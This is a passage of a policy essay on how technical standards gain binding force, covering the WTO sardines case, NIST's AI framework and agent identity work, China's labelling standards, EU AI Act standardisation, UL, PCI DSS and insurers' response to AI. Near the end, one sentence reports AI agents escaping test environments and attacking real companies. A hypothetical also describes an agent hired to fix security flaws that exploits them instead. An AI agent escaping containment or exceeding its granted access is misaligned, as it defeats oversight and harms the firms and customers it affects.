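*EC–Sardines* (2002) tested the duty. A European regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a species that lives mainly in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru canned a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body for food standards, had a standard that covered *Sardina pilchardus* and 20 other species, and let sellers call the others sardines if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific". Peru complained that Europe had ignored this standard.

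Europe argued that its consumers expected "sardines" to mean the local fish. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would be effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so. It also held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. It rejected Europe's argument that the duty to use international standards covered only those adopted by consensus. In 2003 Europe changed its rule to let other species be called sardines with a qualifier. The Codex standard was voluntary, but it overrode a binding regulation because a separate treaty attached consequences to ignoring it.

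That deterrent is weaker today. A state that wins at the WTO can eventually get permission to retaliate with tariffs. But the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing state can often stall a case by appealing.

The duty may also matter less for AI than for goods such as fish. It applies only to goods, so it would cover a medical device with AI inside, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's treaty on services has no equally strong duty. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which makes it a poor template for product rules. An international standard must also come from a body open to all WTO members, which excludes a single company's safety policy and any framework that one government writes for itself.

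### NIST's voluntary framework

The best-known American text on AI risk, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is of that last kind. It groups its advice under four functions. An organisation should "govern" by assigning responsibility, "map" where and how it will use a system, "measure" the risks and "manage" them. The organisation can use as much or as little of the framework as it likes. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST consulted widely on drafts but wrote the text itself, and it cannot punish anyone who ignores the framework.

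Some state laws reward firms that use the framework. Incorporating it at the federal level would require a regulation that cites it, and Congress has given no agency general power to regulate the safety of AI models. An agency with authority over a particular product, such as a medical device, could cite parts of the framework, but it would have to turn broad advice into requirements that an inspector can check.

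The choice of edition would also matter here. NIST is revising the framework, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A law that cited the 2023 edition would keep those passages, but under a law that cited whichever edition was current, the deletions would take effect without a vote in any legislature.

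### What the agent initiative has produced

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents standards mainly as a way to win trust and speed up adoption, and refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency's guidelines will inform standards that industry develops. For the guidelines to bind anyone by this route, an industry body would have to turn them into a standard, and a regulator would then have to cite that standard.

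The work on security began in January with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. Respondents thought ordinary cybersecurity practice still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help firms share information and promote standards, but showed little interest in a new regime. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often asked NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks.

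The project on agents' identity started from a February concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its most detailed product so far is NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*. Many people give an agent their own password, so the records don't show whether the person or the agent acted. Others give it a long-lived digital key that works for anyone who steals it. The post recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to the person or system that runs it, and narrow permissions that expire quickly. Businesses can do much of this with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets someone grant a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Consumer agents are harder to manage because a shop's website may not be able to tell an agent from its owner.

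The post also cautions against relying on human approval, because users who are asked for permission too often learn to click "allow" without reading. There may be no standard for this problem yet, though developers are trying remedies such as having the user approve a whole plan in advance.

Booth (2026) published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. The practical demonstration has yet to start. Galluzzo (2026) still described it as planned in a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre in charge, was more cautious that month, calling the project "potential" on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but was still asking whether a demonstration was the right response. After nine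 months, the identity project therefore had no finished requirements that a regulator could cite.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and NIST has been relabelling its pages. CAISI now appears as CAISSI, and under that name it published NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability people gain from using a model, for example to do something dangerous.

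### China's compulsory standards

In China a standard can be compulsory without any regulation citing it. National standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with "GB/T" are recommended. The Standardization Law limits mandatory standards to matters such as health, safety and national security, and forbids firms to make, sell or import products that don't meet them. Under the WTO's definitions, a mandatory GB standard for a product is a technical regulation, even though it is called a standard. The Standardization Law also requires the government to publish mandatory standards free of charge, which avoids the American dispute over paywalled standards that have become law.

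GB 45438-2025 sets out how to label AI-generated content. The authorities issued it in February 2025 and it took effect on 1 September, less than a year after they published a draft. The standard is far more specific than NIST's framework. The height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. A video must show a label for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Files must also contain hidden data identifying the service that produced them.

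The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and three other bodies issued labelling measures that took effect on the same day. The measures set out who has to apply the labels and require online platforms to check uploads for the hidden data. Officials can therefore penalise a service that leaves the labels out. The labels may not reduce deception, because a user can crop a caption and a screenshot normally loses the hidden data. The measures also let a service supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility, as long as the service keeps a record for six months.

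A recommended standard can bind Chinese firms too. GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, is formally voluntary, but it grew out of a 2024 document that companies used for the security assessment they had to pass before offering a chatbot to the public. That document set numerical limits, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. For example, at least 90 per cent of a model's answers had to be acceptable in a test of at least 1,000 questions. Much of what it counted as unacceptable was political, starting with content that undermines "core socialist values". The Chinese state could set a precise threshold and decide the test's purpose without waiting for developers to agree.

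## The European Union's presumption of conformity

When an American regulation cites a private standard, firms have to follow it, but European Union law usually lets them choose whether to follow a harmonised standard. A firm can meet the law in its own way, but then it has to show that its way meets the requirements. If it follows the standard, it gains a presumption of conformity, and public authorities have to prove that it has broken the law, according to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

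### The New Approach

Until the 1980s the European Community tried to write technical details into its directives. Governments usually had to agree unanimously, and negotiations over a single product could last for years. In 1985 the governments adopted the New Approach, under which legislation states only "essential requirements", such as a requirement that a product not endanger its users, and private standards bodies write the technical details. The first directive of this kind, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels such as tanks for compressed air. Directives on toys, machinery and medical devices followed.

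Lawmakers no longer had to amend a directive whenever the technology changed, and manufacturers got one set of specifications for the whole market, much as American boiler makers had wanted from ASME. But private committees now decide much of what the law means in practice. Following their standard can be the only practical way to demonstrate compliance, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

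The EU recognises three standards bodies for this work: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical technology and ETSI for telecommunications. Like ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC have national standards institutes as members.

Regulation 1025/2012 governs how these bodies and the Commission work together. The Commission consults national officials before sending a request that sets out the subjects, the legal requirements to cover and a deadline. The standards body has a month to say whether it accepts. National institutes nominate experts, who write a draft. Anyone may comment on the draft through a national institute during a public enquiry. The institutes then hold a formal vote, weighted towards more populous countries. Since an amendment in 2022, only national institutes from the EU and its close trading partners in the European Economic Area may make the main decisions on a requested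 standard, which keeps companies from voting on it directly.

The Commission compares the finished standard with its request and with the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard by number and title in the Official Journal, without publishing the text. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

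### What the Court of Justice changed

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court had the power to interpret a document written by a private body.

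In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because such a standard forms part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard, monitors the drafting and gives the result legal effect by citing it. The ruling did not make harmonised standards compulsory, and it left Irish courts free to decide under their own contract law whether the stone Irish Asphalt had supplied was fit to sell.

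The ruling made the Commission more careful. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission lists a new template for requests, written guidance for the officials who check standards, and closer supervision of the drafting. It also moved citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. But closer scrutiny can delay a standard. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to check standards, the consultants often found faults so late that a committee had to revise a finished text. For AI, the Commission uses its own staff and sends them to the committee's meetings as observers.

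Public.Resource.Org, the charity that won the American case over copied standards, also sought free access to standards in Europe. In 2018 it and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were copyright works that national institutes sell, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they were part of EU law and people need to read them to find out whether a product complies.

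The Court's ruling concerned what the Commission must hand over when somebody asks. It did not abolish the copyright or order anyone to post standards online. It also did not address drafts, minutes or the names of the people who write a standard, and those have since become the main subject of dispute over AI.

### How the AI Act uses standards

The AI Act of 2024 applies the New Approach to AI systems, which are much harder to specify than air tanks. Most of its technical requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others perform tasks that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. The main duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

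Under Article 40, compliance with harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its 2025 request for standards that, for high-risk systems, this presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which deal with the system itself. Article 17 separately requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on. The 2024 wording of Article 40 does not mention Article 17, but the Commission has treated compliance with a quality management standard as able to create the presumption too.

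Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, for instance one that neglects fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

Article 43 determines who assesses whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of tasks, including hiring software, assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover those requirements. Otherwise they must pay a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure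 in that product's own safety law. Following a standard may therefore save a biometrics company the cost of an outside assessment, whereas a provider of hiring software can assess its own system whether or not it follows one.

### JTC 21 and the missed deadline

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. This gave them less than two years, while an ordinary ISO standard takes about three. Lawmakers were also still negotiating the Act that the standards had to support.

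JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the AI Act differ on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of a management system. ISO's management standards generally define risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

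In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and with how the standards fitted together. The April deadline passed without a finished standard. Later that year the Commission issued a new request that aligned the work with the final text of the Act.

That October, the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work with a package of measures they called exceptional and temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft then went well, the institutes would skip the formal vote. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter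 of 2026.

Both parts of the shortcut are open to objection. A few experts make most of the drafting decisions, and a charity or small firm that can spare one person for occasional meetings is less likely to have someone among them. When the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next edition, according to CEN and CENELEC. A country could therefore support a draft, point out a real mistake in it and still see the mistake published. The Commission could then cite that first edition, and providers could rely on it until a better one replaced it.

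CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the consumer, environmental, trade-union and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part in standards work, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission can also refuse to cite a faulty standard. This is a real safeguard against a standard that conflicts with the Act, but a weaker one against a lawful choice that most outsiders would have opposed.

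### The first standard and the postponement

JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management system in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC released the draft for public enquiry, *prEN 18286* (2025), in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the final version in July 2026, announcing in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything." The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard took effect for the AI Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because the standard is now part of EU law, anyone should be able to ask the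 Commission for a copy under the 2024 ruling.

By then the duties it was meant to support had been postponed. Providers of systems for the tasks listed in the Act were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, and providers of AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before the first of those dates, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble include the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their own authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

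The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards or other help were available, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Still, JTC 21 had helped to delay the law by sixteen months by not finishing its work, although it had no power to command anyone. The Commission could have written common specifications after the missed deadline, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. It preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 because the committee's drafts reflect agreement among industry and other groups.

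When EN 18286 came out, CEN and CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as work to come. Their target date for the delayed drafts is the end of December 2026. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard adopted on the last day of the year would give providers a presumption of conformity from early April 2027, eight months before the first duties apply. That is workable for a company that has followed the drafts but tight for one that waits for the final text. A further six-month delay would leave about two months.

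In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expected the postponement to have little effect on JTC 21's work. But Regulation 2026/1744 also calls on the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for products such as medical devices. These are to build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited.

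### What a maker of hiring software gains

Suppose a company with 120 employees and a turnover of €40 million sells software that ranks job applicants and follows EN 18286 in full. Its duties as a provider start in December 2027. Harmonised standards normally end with an Annex ZA, which matches their clauses to legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there. EN 18286 deals with quality management, so it does not cover most of what the Act requires of the software.

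| Article | What it asks of the company | Does EN 18286 give a presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find out how the ranking could harm applicants and reduce the risk | No |
| 10, data | Use suitable, representative data and check it for bias | No |
| 12, logging | Make the software record events automatically | No |
| 13, information | Tell employers how accurate the software is and where it fails | No |
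| 14, human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand and overrule the ranking | No |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and resist attacks | No |
| 17, quality management | Keep procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents | Yes |

In the last row, the company follows the Act's self-assessment procedure, which requires a provider to verify that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. EN 18286 helps by turning that general duty into clauses the company can check one at a time. If an authority later doubts the company's procedures, the authority has to show why following the standard was not enough.

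Suppose the software turns out to favour men, shortlisting 30 of every 100 male applicants but only 24 of every 100 female applicants with similar qualifications. The company tested for bias before release, recorded the result and had a manager approve it, as its procedures required. EN 18286 helps the company show that it had proper procedures, but not that the training data were good enough under Article 10 or that the remaining risk was acceptable under Article 9. Meeting the standard is also not a defence if a rejected applicant sues the employer under discrimination law.

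A company of this size also faces a lower maximum fine than a large one. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, which here is €1.2 million. Regulation 2026/1744 also lets all such firms, rather than only the smallest as before, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Some may decide they do not need the full standard unless their customers ask for it.

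### Who sits on the committee

Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, had counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together making up 55 per cent of the membership. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. About 13 members, or 9 per cent, represented civil society.

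The Commission, by contrast, cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two sets of figures may be compatible, because people who describe themselves as independent could include consultants whom the Observatory counted with business. Outsiders cannot check this, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, the membership list there does not give employers, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

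A headcount is a poor measure of influence in any case. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that represents small firms, leads the working group that hosted the quality management standard. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But their funding is limited. The Commission's annual grants for all standards work, not just AI, average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions.

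The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 and said this answer was hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

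The Commission then acknowledged a duty to monitor the work in detail, but still opposed disclosure. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, saying that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI developers, the people who know the technology best.

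This last point is a sound argument against excluding industry experts, but publishing the name of an expert's employer would exclude nobody. It would also let outsiders notice a case like *Hydrolevel*, in which the officers of an ASME subcommittee used its authority against a competitor of one officer's employer. The Commission's main comment on disclosure itself was that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

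In an April letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho acknowledged that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. When the inquiry closed on 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open and made several suggestions.

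The decision clears only the Commission, not the committee, because an Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions but not private bodies such as CEN. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to follow the suggestions. The finding that the Commission checks standards properly answers part of the complaint, since industry cannot turn a draft into law without an official's approval. But the public does not learn from it who argued for which clause.

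### Engineers and fundamental rights

Some critics would object even to an open and balanced committee. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. European standards committees have long decided how strong a toy or a tank must be. In its request on AI, the Commission also asked them to reduce risks to fundamental rights, which Anjinho observed involves broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

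The hiring software shortlists women at 80 per cent of the rate for men. American regulators have used 80 per cent as a rule of thumb since 1978, so the software would pass under a standard with the same threshold, but it would fail if the threshold were 90 per cent. Engineers can measure the ratio and report how uncertain it is, but their training does not equip them to decide how much unequal treatment applicants should have to accept.

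The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards makes this harder. Under it, requirements should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and standards writers should avoid interpreting the law. A committee can usually do all of this for the strength of a tank, but any numerical limit it set for bias would amount to an interpretation of what the law tolerates. It can avoid this problem by letting each provider choose its own limit, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

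It seems more defensible for engineers to specify how to measure bias and for legislators or equality authorities to decide how much is acceptable. The AI Act does not divide the work this way, although Article 41 would let the Commission set a limit itself and be politically accountable for it.

### What happens while standards are late

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that when standards are late, providers write the rules. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If no standard defines "appropriate", the hiring company chooses a definition. Under the self-assessment in Article 43, it then tests its software against that definition and signs its own declaration of conformity. Its interpretation stands unless an authority investigates.

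A company that uses its own definition of compliance instead of a standard takes a risk, because it has no presumption of conformity. An authority may reject its definition and impose a fine. But the authority would then need its own criterion, and would have to defend it against a company that knows its software far better. An authority with few staff will probably open few such cases.

Although companies help to write the standards, they have less control in a committee than when they write their own rules. In JTC 21 a company has to persuade competitors, and consumer groups and trade unions can at least object. The resulting standard is the same for every provider, the Commission reviews it, and after citation anyone can ask to read it. A company that sets its own test faces none of these checks, and its rivals may choose easier tests.

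Postponing the Act's duties has delayed the problem, but it also leaves job applicants without the Act's protections for longer. If the Commission has still not cited standards on data and accuracy by December 2027, Cofone's argument will apply to every company that sells hiring software in the EU. Guidance from the Commission could narrow the range of acceptable answers, but it would not carry the presumption of conformity that makes a harmonised standard worth following.

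## Market power: standards imposed by buyers, insurers and dominant firms

A company that controls something others need can make a standard binding without help from the law. It writes the standard into its contracts and refuses to deal with anyone who won't comply. The penalty for not complying is the lost business. An insurer can withhold cover, a card network can cut off payments, and a large buyer can take its order elsewhere. None of them has to wait for a legislature or prove a violation in court, so this route can be quick. It also gives private companies power over people who had no say in the rules.

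*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a seal that the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and appliance makers, gave to appliances that passed its tests. The association twice refused the seal to Radiant Burners' ceramic heater, which was almost impossible to sell because utilities would not supply gas for appliances without the seal. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors influenced them, and the Supreme Court let the company sue under antitrust law.

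### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers in the 1890s had reason to care about electric wiring because they paid when it burned a building down. William Merrill, an engineer who had worked for Boston's fire insurers, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, and a year later Merrill founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers' associations paid for the first laboratory, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade body, later sponsored it.

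A manufacturer sent UL a sample and paid a fee. If the product passed, UL added it to a published list. Insurers could then charge more to cover a building with unlisted equipment, or refuse to cover it. Owners needed insurance, often because a mortgage lender required it, so electricians and shops had reason to stock listed goods. Submission was voluntary, but manufacturers that didn't submit their products lost customers.

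UL's visible mark came later, after a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people in 1903. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill was apparently struck by how easily sellers could market worthless fire protection products, and he started a label service in 1906. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the label. UL's marks now go on more than 22 billion products a year.

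UL tested household goods for risks of shock, fire and injury, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. In 1913 UL replaced the word "approved" with "Listed and Inspected". The mark was never a promise that a product worked well, as an introduction to a reprint of Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) points out.

UL seems to have been willing to reject products. According to the company history, it listed no flat iron until 1926, when one with automatic temperature control passed. UL's sponsors would have paid for many of the fires caused by products that a lenient test let through. But much of the early history comes from UL and its supporters. Brearley (1923), for example, describes an institution "organized for service—not profit", and UL owned the book's copyright.

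The insurers also helped bring the mark into law. The National Board promoted some of the first building and fire codes, according to FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*, and UL's engineers worked on early electrical codes. Cities that adopted the National Electrical Code required "approved" equipment. Most local inspectors had no laboratory, so they generally accepted UL's listing as proof. Equipment could therefore fail a city inspection because it lacked the mark, which insurers had created for their own use.

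The federal government went further when OSHA's early workplace rules named UL and Factory Mutual as the laboratories whose approval counted. A smaller rival, MET Laboratories, sued to end this arrangement. In 1988 OSHA set up a programme under which any laboratory can apply for recognition if it is competent and independent of the manufacturers it serves. About 20 laboratories now have that status, and many of them test products against standards that UL wrote. The change ended UL's privileged position without weakening the written standards. It also let manufacturers shop around for a lenient laboratory, which is why OSHA audits the ones it recognises.

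### Card payments and PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is meant to prevent the theft of card numbers held by shops and payment processors. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and the card networks announced a joint council to manage it in 2006, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers, restricting access to them, keeping logs and testing security regularly. Version 4.0, released in 2022, expanded the document from 139 pages to 360.

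A shop usually contracts with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments on its behalf, rather than with a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The networks' rules make the acquirer responsible for its shops, and the acquirer puts the same duties into its contract with each shop. After a breach, the network charges the acquirer, which recovers the money from the shop. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, is not involved in enforcement, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

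Merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year on one network need a full annual assessment. Many choose and pay an assessor from the council's list. Most small shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

Guides for merchants commonly quote fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, though what a shop pays depends on its contract. Charges after a breach can be much larger. Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million after hackers broke into the shoe retailer's network in 2010, and the banks passed the charge on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had not violated the standard. In Utah, a bank took about $10,000 from the account of the owners of Cisero's, a restaurant, and sued them for roughly $80,000 more. The owners fought the bank, saying investigators had found no proof that anyone had stolen card data from them.

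Even with these penalties, many firms do not stay fully compliant. Verizon, which sells security assessments, examines draft reports written some months before a firm's annual assessment is due. It found that 55.4 per cent of firms met every requirement in 2016, 27.9 per cent in 2019, 43.4 per cent in 2020 and 14.3 per cent in 2023. Nearly all of the firms had passed an earlier assessment, so many evidently meet the requirements when they are assessed but fail to keep meeting them afterwards.

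The 2023 figure looks worse than it is, because a firm fails if it lacks even one control, and the average firm lacked only 4.5 per cent of the controls that applied to it. Verizon also thinks that preparing for version 4.0 distracted firms that year. The sample was also small. The report's percentages are consistent with a group of 63 firms, nine of them fully compliant, and a group of only 34 the year before.

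### Does it prevent breaches or move the bill?

The card industry's best evidence comes from investigations of thefts. Information Security Buzz reported that Verizon's investigations of card breaches up to 2017 had found no firm that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Only 8.4 per cent of breached firms had the required logging and monitoring in place, according to eWeek.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Investigators who know that something went wrong will search until they find a gap, and the gap may have nothing to do with the theft. Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, the year thieves stole data on more than 100 million cards from it. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from its tills. If a firm loses its compliant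 status whenever it suffers a breach, nobody can find a compliant firm with a breach. Verizon's Chris Novak conceded a related point in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*, that firms that stay compliant do not necessarily have more effective controls.

The National Retail Federation had a different complaint. It told a House subcommittee in 2009 that the rules moved risk from banks and card companies to shops. It argued that shops kept card numbers largely because the banks required them for settling disputes, and that dropping that requirement would be a better remedy.

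Moving the cost to shops can be justified, because a shop that leaks card numbers mostly harms banks and cardholders, and without a penalty it would spend too little on security. But shops could not redesign the card, and American banks kept issuing cards with a magnetic stripe, which is easy to copy, long after European banks had moved to chips. The more of the loss the banks could recover from shops, the less reason they had to replace the stripe. PCI DSS probably prevented some thefts while letting the banks put off a better solution.

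### When a private enforcer serves safety

A private company has reason to enforce a safety standard if it pays for the accidents that the standard prevents. Suppose an insurer can require a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million fire from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which saves $10,000 a year on average. Requiring it costs the insurer $2,000 a year in inspections and lost customers. If the insurer covers the whole loss, it comes out $8,000 ahead. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on neighbours whom it doesn't have to pay, it saves only $1,000 and has no reason to require the safeguard, even though the total saving is still $10,000.

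Very large losses cause a similar problem, because insurers cap what they will pay. In the 1950s private insurers offered at most $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Insurers had little reason to pay for preventing damage beyond their $60 million share, and a federal regulator took on most of the responsibility for reactor safety.

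New risks are also hard to insure because, without past claims, an insurer can't tell how much a safeguard reduces losses or what premium to charge. The simplest response may be to exclude the risk. This can change as claims accumulate. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began refusing customers who did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

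### Insurers and AI losses

Insurers are only beginning to deal with AI, and some have started with exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can attach one to a general liability policy, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. The insurer doesn't have to test the customer's AI to do this, so a careful company loses the same cover as a careless one. A customer may not notice the exclusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that such changes tend to arrive quietly in renewal documents.

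*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the US government should help build an AI insurance market, and treats insurance as a way to speed up adoption. Cyber insurers, however, have not retreated much. They are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). They began reviewing their policy wording as AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked real companies, causing no reported damage.

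The hard cases for insurers involve agents that have permission to be in the system. A company might let an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose customers' data. Most cyber policies are written for incidents involving hackers or unauthorised access, but here there would be no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access either. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that works as designed, and for a failure of one widely used model that hits many customers at once. Insurers normally spread the risk of accidents across their customers, which doesn't work when the same accident hits all of them together.

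Other insurers sell separate AI policies. HSB, the boiler insurer, introduced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts the limits of available policies at $2 million to $50 million.

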